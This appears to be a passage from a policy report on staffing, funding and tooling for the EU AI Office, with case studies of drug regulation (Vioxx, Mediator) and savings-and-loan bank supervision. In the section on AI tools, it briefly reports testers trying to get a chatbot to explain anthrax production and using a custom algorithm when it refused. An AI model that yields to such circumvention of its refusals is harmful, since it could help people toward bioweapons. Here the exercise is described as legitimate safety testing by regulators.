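| Twice as many releases | 8,760 | 44 |
| 137.5 days for each release | 12,900 | 65 |
| Both changes | 22,800 | 114 |

None of these totals allows for spare time, and delays grow quickly when a team is nearly always busy. Keeping the team busy only 80% of the time requires a quarter more people, which raises the original estimate from 29 to 37 and the highest from 114 to about 143. Adding one manager for every ten staff raises the highest to 157.

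Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stricter enforcement, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The German lawmaker Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the two units. If the original estimate were right, 160 would be more than five times the number needed. If releases doubled and each needed a review as thorough as METR's, 160 would be about right. The close match with 157 is partly luck, but it does show that 160 is not extravagant. The number needed depends mainly on how deeply the office has to look at each release.

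The AI Office could avoid much of this work by concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wants it to do. Touzet told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. If the office spent 137.5 person-days on each release from four leading providers and 10 on each of the rest, it would need 6,780 person-days, or about 34 staff, only 5 more than in the original estimate.

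Such a policy depends on knowing who the leaders are. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. The Next Web reports that developers ranked it above OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models on a coding leaderboard. An office that had put Moonshot in the 10-day group would have had to change its plans quickly, and nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

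The estimate also leaves out some of the two units' duties, including supervising providers' own products and AI systems inside very large platforms. This work involves handling complaints and serious incidents, supervising tests in real-world conditions and imposing penalties, all of which requires resources, according to the financial statement in a proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union. Even with 40 new colleagues, the 72 people could not spend all their time on frontier models. They may have enough time to watch a few leading providers carefully, but probably not to conduct METR-style reviews of all 12.

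### Borrowing other people's staff

The AI Act's **Scientific Panel** has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to Politis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair. Panel members can issue alerts and evaluate models for the office.

The panel's 60 experts would nearly double the headcount of the two units, but most of them have other jobs. If each gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 person-days, equivalent to 6 full-time staff. National authorities can also ask for its help (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The panel seems most useful for rare expertise, such as that of a virologist whom the office needs for two weeks a year, and least useful for daily work.

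**Contractors** can add working days. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Christoph points out that few organisations are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and that those organisations also work with the companies. Contractors also need access to the models, and hiring more of them doesn't provide it. The Next Web reported in July that the office and its external evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

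A regulator can also make companies pay for outside reviews. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. These audits will give the state regular evidence without a large staff of its own, but someone has to set the standard that auditors apply. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework without assessing whether the framework was any good. If the developer also chooses the auditor, it has an obvious reason to pick a lenient one.

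Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's financial regulators can require a report on a bank or other firm from a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consultancy. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can approve the firm's choice of reviewer or appoint one itself, and the firm pays either way. This works well for a narrow question that needs many hours of work, such as whether a bank's customer records are accurate.

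If reviewers of this kind took over the six investigations in the estimate, and officials spent 30 days on each to set the questions and check the answers, the regulator would save 720 person-days, or the work of between 3 and 4 staff. It could not save much more, because officials need to understand a report to judge whether to believe it. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but it does not make the provider pay for them. Requiring providers to pay would be a modest and sensible change.

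In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and two other organisations point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a provider used and what its tests found. Reviewers could do some of that checking, provided they answer to the regulator.

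The EU's AI Office can also draw on other governments' work. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing shared testing methods, according to Christoph. If Britain's institute has already measured how well a model finds software flaws, the AI Office gains little by repeating the whole test. But companies give the institute early access voluntarily, and may give less if its results can lead to a European fine. The law is less of an obstacle than a lack of trust, because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

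For now, the EU's AI Office is more likely to provide expertise to national authorities than to receive it from them. According to Marcelin, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The financial statement also cites national authorities' difficulty in finding specialists as a reason to move work to the AI Office.

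### AI tools for regulators

Regulators can also use AI to do some of the work, and Britain's testers already automate part of their testing. The Star describes one session in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and used a custom algorithm when it refused.

In the workload estimate, automation helps most with reviewing releases. If software cut each review from 40 days to 20, the regulator would save 1,440 person-days, or about 7 staff. Halving the time for incident reports would save only about 2 staff. The savings would be larger for deeper reviews, if the software could be trusted to do them.

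In METR's investigation at OpenAI, the model that analysed the agents' transcripts made errors that the team was slow to catch. A regulator that uses models for this work could reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to models from two competing companies, having staff read the passages where the two analyses differ, and checking a random sample of the rest. It should also run the models on its own computers, because sending one provider's secrets to another provider's servers would be a serious breach of confidence.

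*AI and the public administration* (IGAS, 2026), a report by three French government inspectorates, found that the most promising tools in public administration were specialised ones, such as those for fraud detection, as long as staff helped to develop them. It also found that French departments were separately building general tools for tasks like summarising and translating, each under its own name. Europe's AI regulators could easily repeat this duplication, with 27 countries each paying for their own tool to sort incident reports. One shared tool would be cheaper and would push all the regulators to use the same terms.

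Providers can use AI tools too. A company that used to answer a request for information with 200 pages can now produce 5,000 at almost no cost, and the regulator will need its own AI to find the 10 relevant pages.

### Taxes or industry fees

The 160 staff that Pour Demain wants would cost about €24 million a year, if each costs €150,000 including office space and support. Computing could cost a similar amount. METR's investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and spending that on each of 72 releases would cost about $29 million.

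The AI Office is funded by taxes through the EU budget. This keeps it independent of the companies it oversees, but its 40 new posts have to compete for money with farming, defence and other EU spending. The Next Web reports that five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its expected tasks. A legislature can correct such a shortfall, but usually only once a year.

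Many older regulators charge the industries they oversee. Banks pay for the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and for the European Central Bank's supervision, and fees supply about nine tenths of the European Medicines Agency's budget. If 12 AI providers shared the €24 million equally, each would pay €2 million, a tiny fraction of what they spend on computing.

The Commission already charges fees to very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The Act caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Several AI developers have large revenues but no profits, so a fee for AI providers should depend on turnover or usage. The EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok in 2025 because the Commission had set its method of calculation in the wrong kind of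 legal act. For AI fees, legislators should write the method into the law itself.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, lets the Department of Financial Services charge large frontier developers fees to cover the running costs of its AI office, much as the department already charges banks and insurers. The AI Act has no similar annual fee for model providers.

The usual objection to funding a regulator through company fees is that it will go easy on the companies that pay them. This is more worrying in AI than in banking because fewer companies would pay. If one company supplied a quarter of the regulator's budget, its threat to leave the market would put pressure on the regulator's managers. The risk is much smaller if companies have no say over the amount and the regulator still receives the money after making decisions they dislike. The fee should not rise with the number of incidents a company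 reports, which would discourage reporting, or with the number of investigations, which would give the regulator a reason to open more of them.

At first, US drug companies' fees could not fund safety monitoring after approval, so a law that charges AI providers fees should list monitoring after release as a permitted use. Fee funding also does not prevent staff cuts by a government that wants a smaller regulator. The OCC and much of the FDA run on industry money, and both have lost staff since 2025.

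## Drug enforcement when capacity is short

In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that about 20 million Americans had taken, because a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA had known of a possible heart risk for more than four years. The case led Congress to give the FDA new powers, data and money, and produced an unusually full record of why the agency had been slow to act.

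### Vioxx from approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck designed Vioxx to reduce that danger. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the office that approves new drugs, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials before approval and that those trials showed no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

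Before Vioxx was approved, an FDA reviewer wrote that it would take a larger database to settle whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The Stanford rheumatologist Gurkirpal Singh cites the reviewer's figures in the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). These events had affected 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx and 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but with so few events, the placebo group would have had one or none about 23% of the time even if the drug were harmless. The FDA had more legal power over the drug before approval than it ever had afterward, and could have withheld approval until Merck supplied the larger database.

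The next large trial, VIGOR, which Merck completed in March 2000, was meant to measure stomach bleeding. It compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious cardiovascular events affected 45 of 4,047 patients on Vioxx and 19 of 4,029 on naproxen, and heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, which FDA reviewers doubted. But the trial could not show how much of the gap was due to Vioxx because it had no placebo group, as untreated patients would have been in too much pain.

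Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not mention them until April 2002. Those 22 months divide roughly as follows.

| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 to February 2001 | 8 | The FDA reviewed the trial and took it to outside advisers, who voted that doctors should know about the risk |
| February to October 2001 | 8 | The FDA did more analysis and drafted a warning |
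| October 2001 to April 2002 | 6 | The FDA and Merck negotiated the wording |

The law required the FDA and the company to agree on a label change. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a Democratic congressman's memo based on Merck and FDA documents, describes the negotiation. The FDA proposed a warning that gave the fivefold figure and advised caution in patients at risk of heart disease. Merck wanted the information in the less prominent "precautions" section. The FDA also wanted a graph showing how the risk grew with time on the drug, but Merck objected. The final label listed the risk as a precaution, omitted the graph and described the significance of the findings as "unknown". The FDA refused, however, to add an analysis of older trials that Merck's sales staff had used to present Vioxx as safer than its rivals.

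The wording mattered a lot to Merck. According to Fox News' *Merck Exec*, a report from one of the later court cases, a company executive acknowledged a forecast that a formal warning would cut sales of the $2.5 billion-a-year drug by $500 million. After the change, Merck told its sales staff to quote the word "unknown" to doctors who asked about new research. The same executive testified that Merck itself had proposed adding the VIGOR data and had twice asked the FDA for a six-month review instead of the usual year. If that testimony is accurate, the FDA's pace explains part of the first 16 months.

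While the FDA was still preparing its proposal for the label, it sent Merck a warning letter for misrepresenting the safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx), as Josefson (2001) reported in *FDA warns Merck over its promotion of rofecoxib*. The agency could act alone against misleading promotion.

Nobody ran a large trial designed to measure Vioxx's heart risk. Merck had considered one, but according to a slide prepared for its executives and cited by Singh, there was "no compelling marketing need" for it. The FDA helped pay for a study of patient records at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group. The study took nearly three years and found in August 2004 that the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high doses of Vioxx as with Celebrex, a rival drug.

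The decisive evidence came a month later from a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. After 18 months, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. Kweder credited the FDA's insistence that Merck monitor heart risks in its continuing trials. Singh called the result lucky, since Merck had designed the trial to win approval for another use. Both accounts can be true, because the FDA influenced what the trial measured but did not control whether anyone ran it.

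Estimates of the harm are rough. David Graham, who worked in the FDA's drug safety office and led the Kaiser study, put the number of extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States at 88,000 to 139,000 (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) gives a possible worldwide figure of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Applying the colon trial's excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients to 80 million users gives about the same figure. But many of those users took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients, so the true total was probably far lower, though still very large.

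### Missing knowledge, staff and power

Until September 2004 the FDA did not know how Vioxx compared with a placebo over a long period, and it could not find out from its database of suspected side effects. Suppose a million older people take a drug, and 1% of them would have had a heart attack that year anyway. If the drug raises the risk by half, 15,000 people will have heart attacks instead of 10,000, and no doctor can tell which patients make up the extra 5,000. The drug safety office reviewed the reports on Vioxx in 2001 and concluded that they could not establish a causal link. AI authorities will have the same difficulty with harms that are already common, such as fraud or suicide.

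More staff and money could have produced an answer sooner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Drug Safety* (2006) that the FDA spent less than $1 million a year on outside research into marketed drugs from 2002 to 2005. One long-term safety trial would have cost $3 million to $7 million. The FDA only partly funded the Kaiser study, and a larger budget might well have shortened the three years it took.

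The FDA also had no general power to order a safety study of a drug already on sale, or to dictate a label. It could propose to withdraw approval, a drastic step it rarely took. In March 2005 Kweder told a Senate committee that the "lapse" had been the delay in changing the label, and that power to require changes "would be helpful", according to Fox News' *FDA Seeks Drug Warning Label Authority*. But an industry spokesman called the existing powers adequate, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*.

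The FDA's weak legal powers seem to explain most of the failure after approval. Its staff had written a strong warning but could not impose it, and Merck's forecast suggests that the warning would have reduced use by about a fifth. But stronger powers would not have shortened the 16 months before negotiations began or changed managers' minds. Graham testified that eight days before the withdrawal, senior FDA officials still saw no safety problem that needed action. Graham was a party to that dispute, and Kweder said that colleagues had raised reasonable questions about the Kaiser study's methods. Even so, by 2004 the agency had apparently stopped looking for reasons to strengthen the warning it had drafted in 2001.

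### The safety office in 2006

GAO compared the office that approved drugs with the one that monitored them afterwards.

| Fiscal year 2005 | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Share paid by industry fees | 52% | 28% |
| Could decide on action after approval | Yes | No |

The safety office advised the approval office, which made the decisions. Only 47 of the safety office's staff worked in the division that looked for harm from marketed drugs. In 2004 they completed about 600 analyses, or about 13 each. The approval office requested 71% of them, and the division started only 7% on its own initiative, a share that had been falling.

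Staff told GAO that their finished work could disappear into a "black hole". The safety office kept a list of its analyses but did not record their recommendations or whether anybody acted on them, so it could not tell GAO what safety measures its staff had proposed in 2004. The office had also had eight directors in ten years, four of them temporary.

For example, in March 2004 the safety staff recommended the strongest type of label warning for the painkiller Bextra, because reports of serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as frequent as for similar drugs. The approval office agreed about five months later, after asking for another analysis. In two other cases, the approval office kept safety staff from presenting their conclusions to outside advisers. One was about suicidal behaviour in children on antidepressants, and senior officials later told GAO that the exclusion had been a mistake.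 The other was about Arava, an arthritis drug that safety staff wanted off the market. The approval office argued that some of the safety staff's cases did not meet the definition of acute liver failure, a scientific objection that does not prove the office was reluctant to act.

GAO cautioned that its four case studies could not represent all of the FDA's decisions. But the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), part of an independent review that the FDA had requested, reached similar conclusions. The Institute's committee held confidential discussions with more than 30 current staff and some former staff. It found shortages of staff and money, but also polarisation between the two groups of reviewers and too little attention from managers to scientific disagreement.

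The safety office was short of staff, but its lack of standing inside the agency was probably the more serious weakness. More analysts would have produced more analyses, which the approval office would still have been free to ignore. Giving the safety office a formal say would have cost little. The FDA later blamed a lack of funding for its delay in doing so, but GAO did not accept that explanation, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

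### Fees that paid for speed

The imbalance between the two offices had much to do with how Congress funded them. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began to pay fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to review 90% of priority applications within 6 months and 90% of standard ones within 12. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 when it renewed the law in 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got useful drugs more than a year sooner, as the law intended.

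None of these fees went to safety monitoring for the first ten years. The 2002 renewal allowed some spending on it, but only for drugs approved after that year and only for their first two or three years on the market. Vioxx, approved in 1999, did not qualify. The FDA also had to report to Congress every year on how fast it reviewed applications, but had no comparable targets for safety work. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the fees had severely skewed the drug centre's focus towards approvals. Its committee strongly preferred tax funding, according to slides from the National Academies, and wanted far fewer restrictions on the fees if Congress kept them.

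The deadlines also put pressure on reviewers. In a government survey, 40% of staff with at least five years at the FDA said that reviews had become worse at allowing in-depth scientific work, mainly because of a lack of time. It is harder to establish whether the FDA approved more dangerous drugs as a result. The share of new drugs later withdrawn rose from 1.56% for 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% for 1997 to 2000, but only 15 drugs were withdrawn between 1985 and 2000, so a few cases could account for the increase.

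*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested the effect more directly by comparing drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In the original results, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later "black box" warning, the strongest kind, were 4.4 times as high (interval 1.2 to 20.5). Such wide intervals suggest that there were very few cases.

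The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre, added that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline would be normal and a poor sign of haste. Three FDA authors replied in the same journal that the study contained errors and that corrected data did not support its conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter accepted some of the errors, pointed out others in the FDA's own records and maintained that the link remained. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near deadlines from 1993 to 2005 had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying three or four of them would noticeably change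 the result.

Difficult applications may also reach the deadline because they take longer to review. But the comparison group included drugs that missed their deadlines, which should have been even harder to review. The study is therefore moderate evidence that time pressure made some decisions worse. The study recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times.

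The FDA's capacity grew quickly during these years, but the law directed that growth to approvals. An AI regulator funded by fees could develop the same imbalance if it had deadlines for answering companies and none for investigating harm.

### The 2007 reform

Congress changed most of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety wording on labels | The FDA negotiated with the company | The FDA can order a change after a short period for discussion |
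| Safety studies after approval | The FDA could require them only in special cases | It can require them when evidence points to a serious risk |
| Limits on how doctors use a drug | By agreement with the company, with few exceptions | The FDA can require them as part of a risk plan |
| Fees for safety monitoring | Only for recently approved drugs | For drugs of any age, plus $225 million over five years |
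| Patient records | Small research contracts | A system covering 100 million people by 2012, which became Sentinel |
| Fines for disobeying these orders | None | Up to $250,000 for a violation, and up to $10 million if it continues |

Under the new procedure, a company has 30 days to respond to a proposed label change. Discussions should then last no more than 30 days, and the FDA has 15 days after that to issue an order. Under these deadlines, the Vioxx negotiation would have taken about two and a half months instead of six. The reform does not limit how long the FDA can take to decide that a label should change, which took 16 months for Vioxx.

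Fines of this size mean little to a company whose drug earns $2.5 billion a year, or almost $7 million a day. The power to order a label change is stronger, because a drug with the wrong label is illegal to sell.

### Studies that came late or never

Before the reform, companies often failed to finish studies they had promised the FDA. GAO cited an estimate that companies completed 17% of promised studies in the mid-1980s and 24% between 1991 and 2003. The FDA had no penalties for most broken promises, so weak law was a good explanation for the low completion rates.

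By December 2015, when GAO published another review, the FDA had been able to require studies and fine companies for eight years. But GAO found that the agency's records of safety issues and required studies were incomplete, out of date and partly wrong, and that its database made systematic analysis difficult. GAO had criticised a similar gap in tracking in 2006. The FDA had also been late in publishing its mandatory reports on the studies. Staff who do not know which studies are overdue cannot pursue the companies responsible, even when the law allows it. This is the clearest case in which capacity explains most of the failure, and the FDA needed accurate records and people to maintain them more than it needed additional scientists.

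Some overdue studies test whether a drug works at all. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, and the company must confirm the benefit later. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. About a third of the 104 had a trial past its original completion date.

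Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in February 2011. In the original trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, mostly outside the United States, and took until 2018 to finish. It found practically no difference, with 11% of the women on Makena and 11.5% of those on a placebo giving birth before 35 weeks.

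The company announced this result in March 2019, and Makena stayed on the market for another four years.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 12 |
| October 2022 | After a public hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal | 24 |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval | 6 |

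The FDA had the legal power to withdraw the drug during this time and needed no further evidence from the company. But the law entitled the company to a hearing, and half of the delay came between the proposal and that hearing, so the procedure explains more of the delay than anything else. The 12 months before the proposal may partly reflect doubt about withdrawal, because the first vote was close and women at risk had no other approved drug. In December 2022 Congress simplified the procedure and let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

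The AI Act also gives companies procedural rights before the Commission can restrict a model. A procedure that took four years would be useless for a model that its maker replaces within months.

### Mediator in France

The French company Servier sold Mediator from 1976 to 2009 as a diabetes treatment, and many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. About 5 million people took it. The drug is chemically related to fenfluramine, a weight-loss drug that left the market worldwide in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. From 1999, French regulators received reports of heart valve damage and high blood pressure in the lungs among Mediator users. Mediator left the Spanish and Italian markets in the following years, but France did not suspend it until November 2009, after Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, had collected cases at her hospital. Estimates of the deaths caused by Mediator range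 from about 500 to 2,100.

The French medicines agency had the power to suspend Mediator throughout. It also had much of the necessary evidence, since its experts had discussed the drug repeatedly. When the national health insurer's analysts examined its records on about a million people with diabetes, they found that Mediator users were hospitalized for valve disease about three times as often as other patients. One doctor had identified the problem with far fewer resources than the agency had.

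France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, reported in January 2011 that the drug Mediator should have been taken off the market in 1999. It said the drug agency worked so closely with industry that the two practically produced expert opinions together, and that the agency gave the benefit of the doubt to the drug instead of the patients. The agency failed mostly because industry influence had weakened its will to act. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter, and fined the agency €303,000 for negligence.

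France replaced the agency and required experts to declare their links with companies. The EU's main reform of drug safety, adopted in 2010, created the committee that now reviews safety signals. The Commission had proposed this reform in 2008, before the Mediator scandal, though it is often described as a response to it. The scandal did lead to a second EU law in 2012, which requires companies to tell regulators why they are taking a drug off the market, even when they do so voluntarily. Servier had withdrawn Mediator from Spain and Italy without citing safety, so the withdrawals did not alert regulators in other countries. AI regulators could similarly require providers to explain why they are retiring a model early.

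### The FDA since 2025

The FDA's staff shortage had begun to affect inspections before the recent cuts. GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDA had inspected 36% fewer drug factories in 2023 than in 2019, and that 16% of its investigator posts were vacant.

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the FDA's nearly 20,000 jobs, but said it would spare inspectors and drug reviewers. The cuts included support staff for both groups, including those who arranged inspectors' travel, and the agency soon had to bring some of them back. In May the FDA promised more unannounced inspections of foreign factories, which need this kind of support. Other experienced staff resigned or retired, and five people headed the drug centre in 2025. GAO had been concerned when the old safety office had eight directors in ten years.

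The loss of staff is much easier to establish than its effect on safety monitoring. The FDA's merger of its reporting databases in March 2026 may have saved some work, so monitoring may not have fallen in proportion to staff. The number of reports received is a poor measure of monitoring, because companies must send them regardless of how many staff there are to read them. Better measures would be how long potential signals stay unresolved, how many required studies are overdue and how long a label change takes after the first internal recommendation. The FDA publishes some information on the first two and very little on the third.

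The capacity gap in this case exists because the government chose to have a smaller agency. No case like Vioxx has emerged so far, but that is little reassurance, because more than four years passed between the VIGOR results and Vioxx's withdrawal. If the agency missed a drug's warning signs in 2025, the drug could still be on sale in 2029.

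## Bank enforcement when capacity is short

When a government cuts a supervisor's staff, it often also loosens the rules, so it is hard to tell which change caused the harm. In bank supervision, an office move in 1983 comes closest to isolating the effect of losing staff. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised almost 500 savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mostly for home mortgages. Its district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. When the office moved to Dallas that September, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, including the chief. Only two field supervisors remained for the whole district.

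### The 1983 office move

Kandrac and Schlusche used the move to measure how supervision affects risk in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The figures here come from their 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, and may differ slightly from the published ones.

The move had nothing to do with the health of the associations. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, an Arkansas senator had helped block it until his death in 1977, and the official reason was Dallas's better airport. The move also left the rules unchanged. The study concentrates on the district's roughly 170 associations with federal charters because they followed the same rules as federal associations everywhere else.

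The office's supervisors could judge the quality of loans and managers and press an association's board to fix problems. Separate examiners, who worked for the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington, mostly checked the accounts against the rules. The office lost nearly all its supervisors in the move, which also disrupted the examiners. Examinations per association fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

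Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change in this district with the change elsewhere over the same period. If risky loans rose from 10% to 16% of assets in the district and from 8% to 9% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes differences that existed before the move and anything that affected the whole country equally. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the move, as they had in the year before it.

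The main comparison group was federal associations in the other 11 districts. The results were similar when the researchers used only associations in the neighbouring Atlanta district for comparison, or paired each association with one close match.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of losing the supervisors |
|---|---|
| Risky property loans and investments | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
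| Growth in assets | 15% to 21% faster |
| Reported capital | Up 0.2 to 0.4 points of assets |
| Capital without accounting devices | Down about 1 point |
| Odds of failure | Up about 30% |
| Cost of a failure | Up 30 to 48 points of the failed association's assets |

Associations in the district looked slightly safer on paper while they became riskier, because they counted items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital, as the rules allowed. A real fall of 1 point in the ratio of capital to assets mattered because the average association's reported ratio was only about 3.5% by the mid-1980s.

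Early in 1986, the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, and risky lending stopped increasing. The visiting staff had never dealt with the associations before, so having someone examine a company seems to matter more than having long experience with it.

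Falling oil prices could also explain the increase in risk, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with Missouri, a similar state outside the district. Neither relied much on oil, but the Arkansas associations took on more risk after the move. Leaving out Texas barely changed the main results. Commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors, showed no comparable increase in risk.

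The estimate of extra failures is rougher. The researchers measured how strongly risky assets predicted failure in other districts and applied that relationship to the extra risk in this one. They estimated about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurer about $5.4 billion.

The insurer also lost more because insolvent associations stayed open longer. Suppose an association owes $2 million more than it owns. If the insurer closes it at once, the loss is $2 million. Suppose instead that it stays open and makes a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $10 million. If it wins, its owners end up with $8 million and the insurer pays nothing. If it loses, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $12 million. The insurer's expected loss is now $6 million, three times what it would have lost by closing the association at once.

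This is strong evidence that a severe loss of supervisors increases risk. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a modest cut. An agency that loses 10% of its staff can drop its least useful work first, but the Dallas office could not do this because it lost almost all of its supervisors within months.

### The savings and loan crisis

The move happened during a larger failure in the savings and loan industry. Around 1980, high interest rates left many associations insolvent or close to it, because they had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. In 1980 and 1982 Congress let them try to recover by expanding into riskier business, including commercial property loans of up to 40% of their assets. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board also lowered the capital they had to hold. At the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff reductions, and the Dallas office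 needed an exemption to recruit more examiners.

More than 1,000 savings and loan associations failed between 1986 and 1995. FDIC economists put the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

Looser rules and missing supervisors each made the other more harmful. Every federal association gained the new lending powers, but those in the Dallas district used them more once their supervisors had left. If the law had still confined them to home mortgages, the same resignations would probably have done less harm. The value of supervisors therefore depends on what the rules allow companies to do.

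The authorities delayed closing insolvent associations, a form of forbearance, partly because the insurer lacked money, though an outsider could easily have mistaken the delay for timidity. An insurer has to pay depositors when it closes an insolvent association, and this one did not have enough money to close them all. Kandrac and Schlusche cite 1989 research by James Barth and colleagues, which found that the authorities became less likely to close an association when the insurance fund had less money.

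At Lincoln Savings in California, by contrast, the problem was a lack of will to act. Supervisors in San Francisco had examined it closely and recommended in 1987 that the government take it over. Five US senators, who had all received campaign money from Lincoln's owner, met with regulators about the case. The Bank Board later moved the case from San Francisco to Washington, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989, at a cost of about $3 billion. More examiners would hardly have helped, because the existing ones had already reached the right conclusion.

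In 1985, the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, got around the budget office by moving the examiners onto the payroll of the regional Home Loan Banks, which the associations owned. Federal limits on hiring and pay no longer applied after the move, and the number of examiners rose quickly, but much of the bad lending had already happened.

### What extra hours of supervision achieve

Bank supervisors more often have to choose which banks get less attention than cope with losing nearly all their staff at once. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) studied that choice in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, using records of the hours Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank. The details below are from a draft (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021).

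Because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, the researchers looked for differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. They used three:

- A bank gets less attention when other banks in the same Federal Reserve district need more.
- The largest banks in a district get extra attention, the pattern that Hirtle and colleagues also used.
- Some smaller, healthy banks have a full examination only every second year, on a schedule that earlier examinations determine.

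All three gave consistent answers. Doubling the hours spent on a bank lowered its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means that the bank fails or receives one of the two worst supervisory ratings. For banks that already had one of those ratings, the reduction was 8 percentage points.

Supervisors gain most from time spent on the weakest banks, and they spend over three times as many hours on them as on the strongest. But the researchers estimate that a tilt towards safer banks weakens this response to risk by about 30%. Supervisors may overestimate the small chance of disaster at a strong bank or underestimate the large chance at a weak one.

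Large banks also need fewer supervisory hours for their size. A bank ten times as large as another needs only about four times as many hours, by the study's estimate. In practice, supervisors give the larger bank about ten times as many, presumably because its failure would do much more damage.

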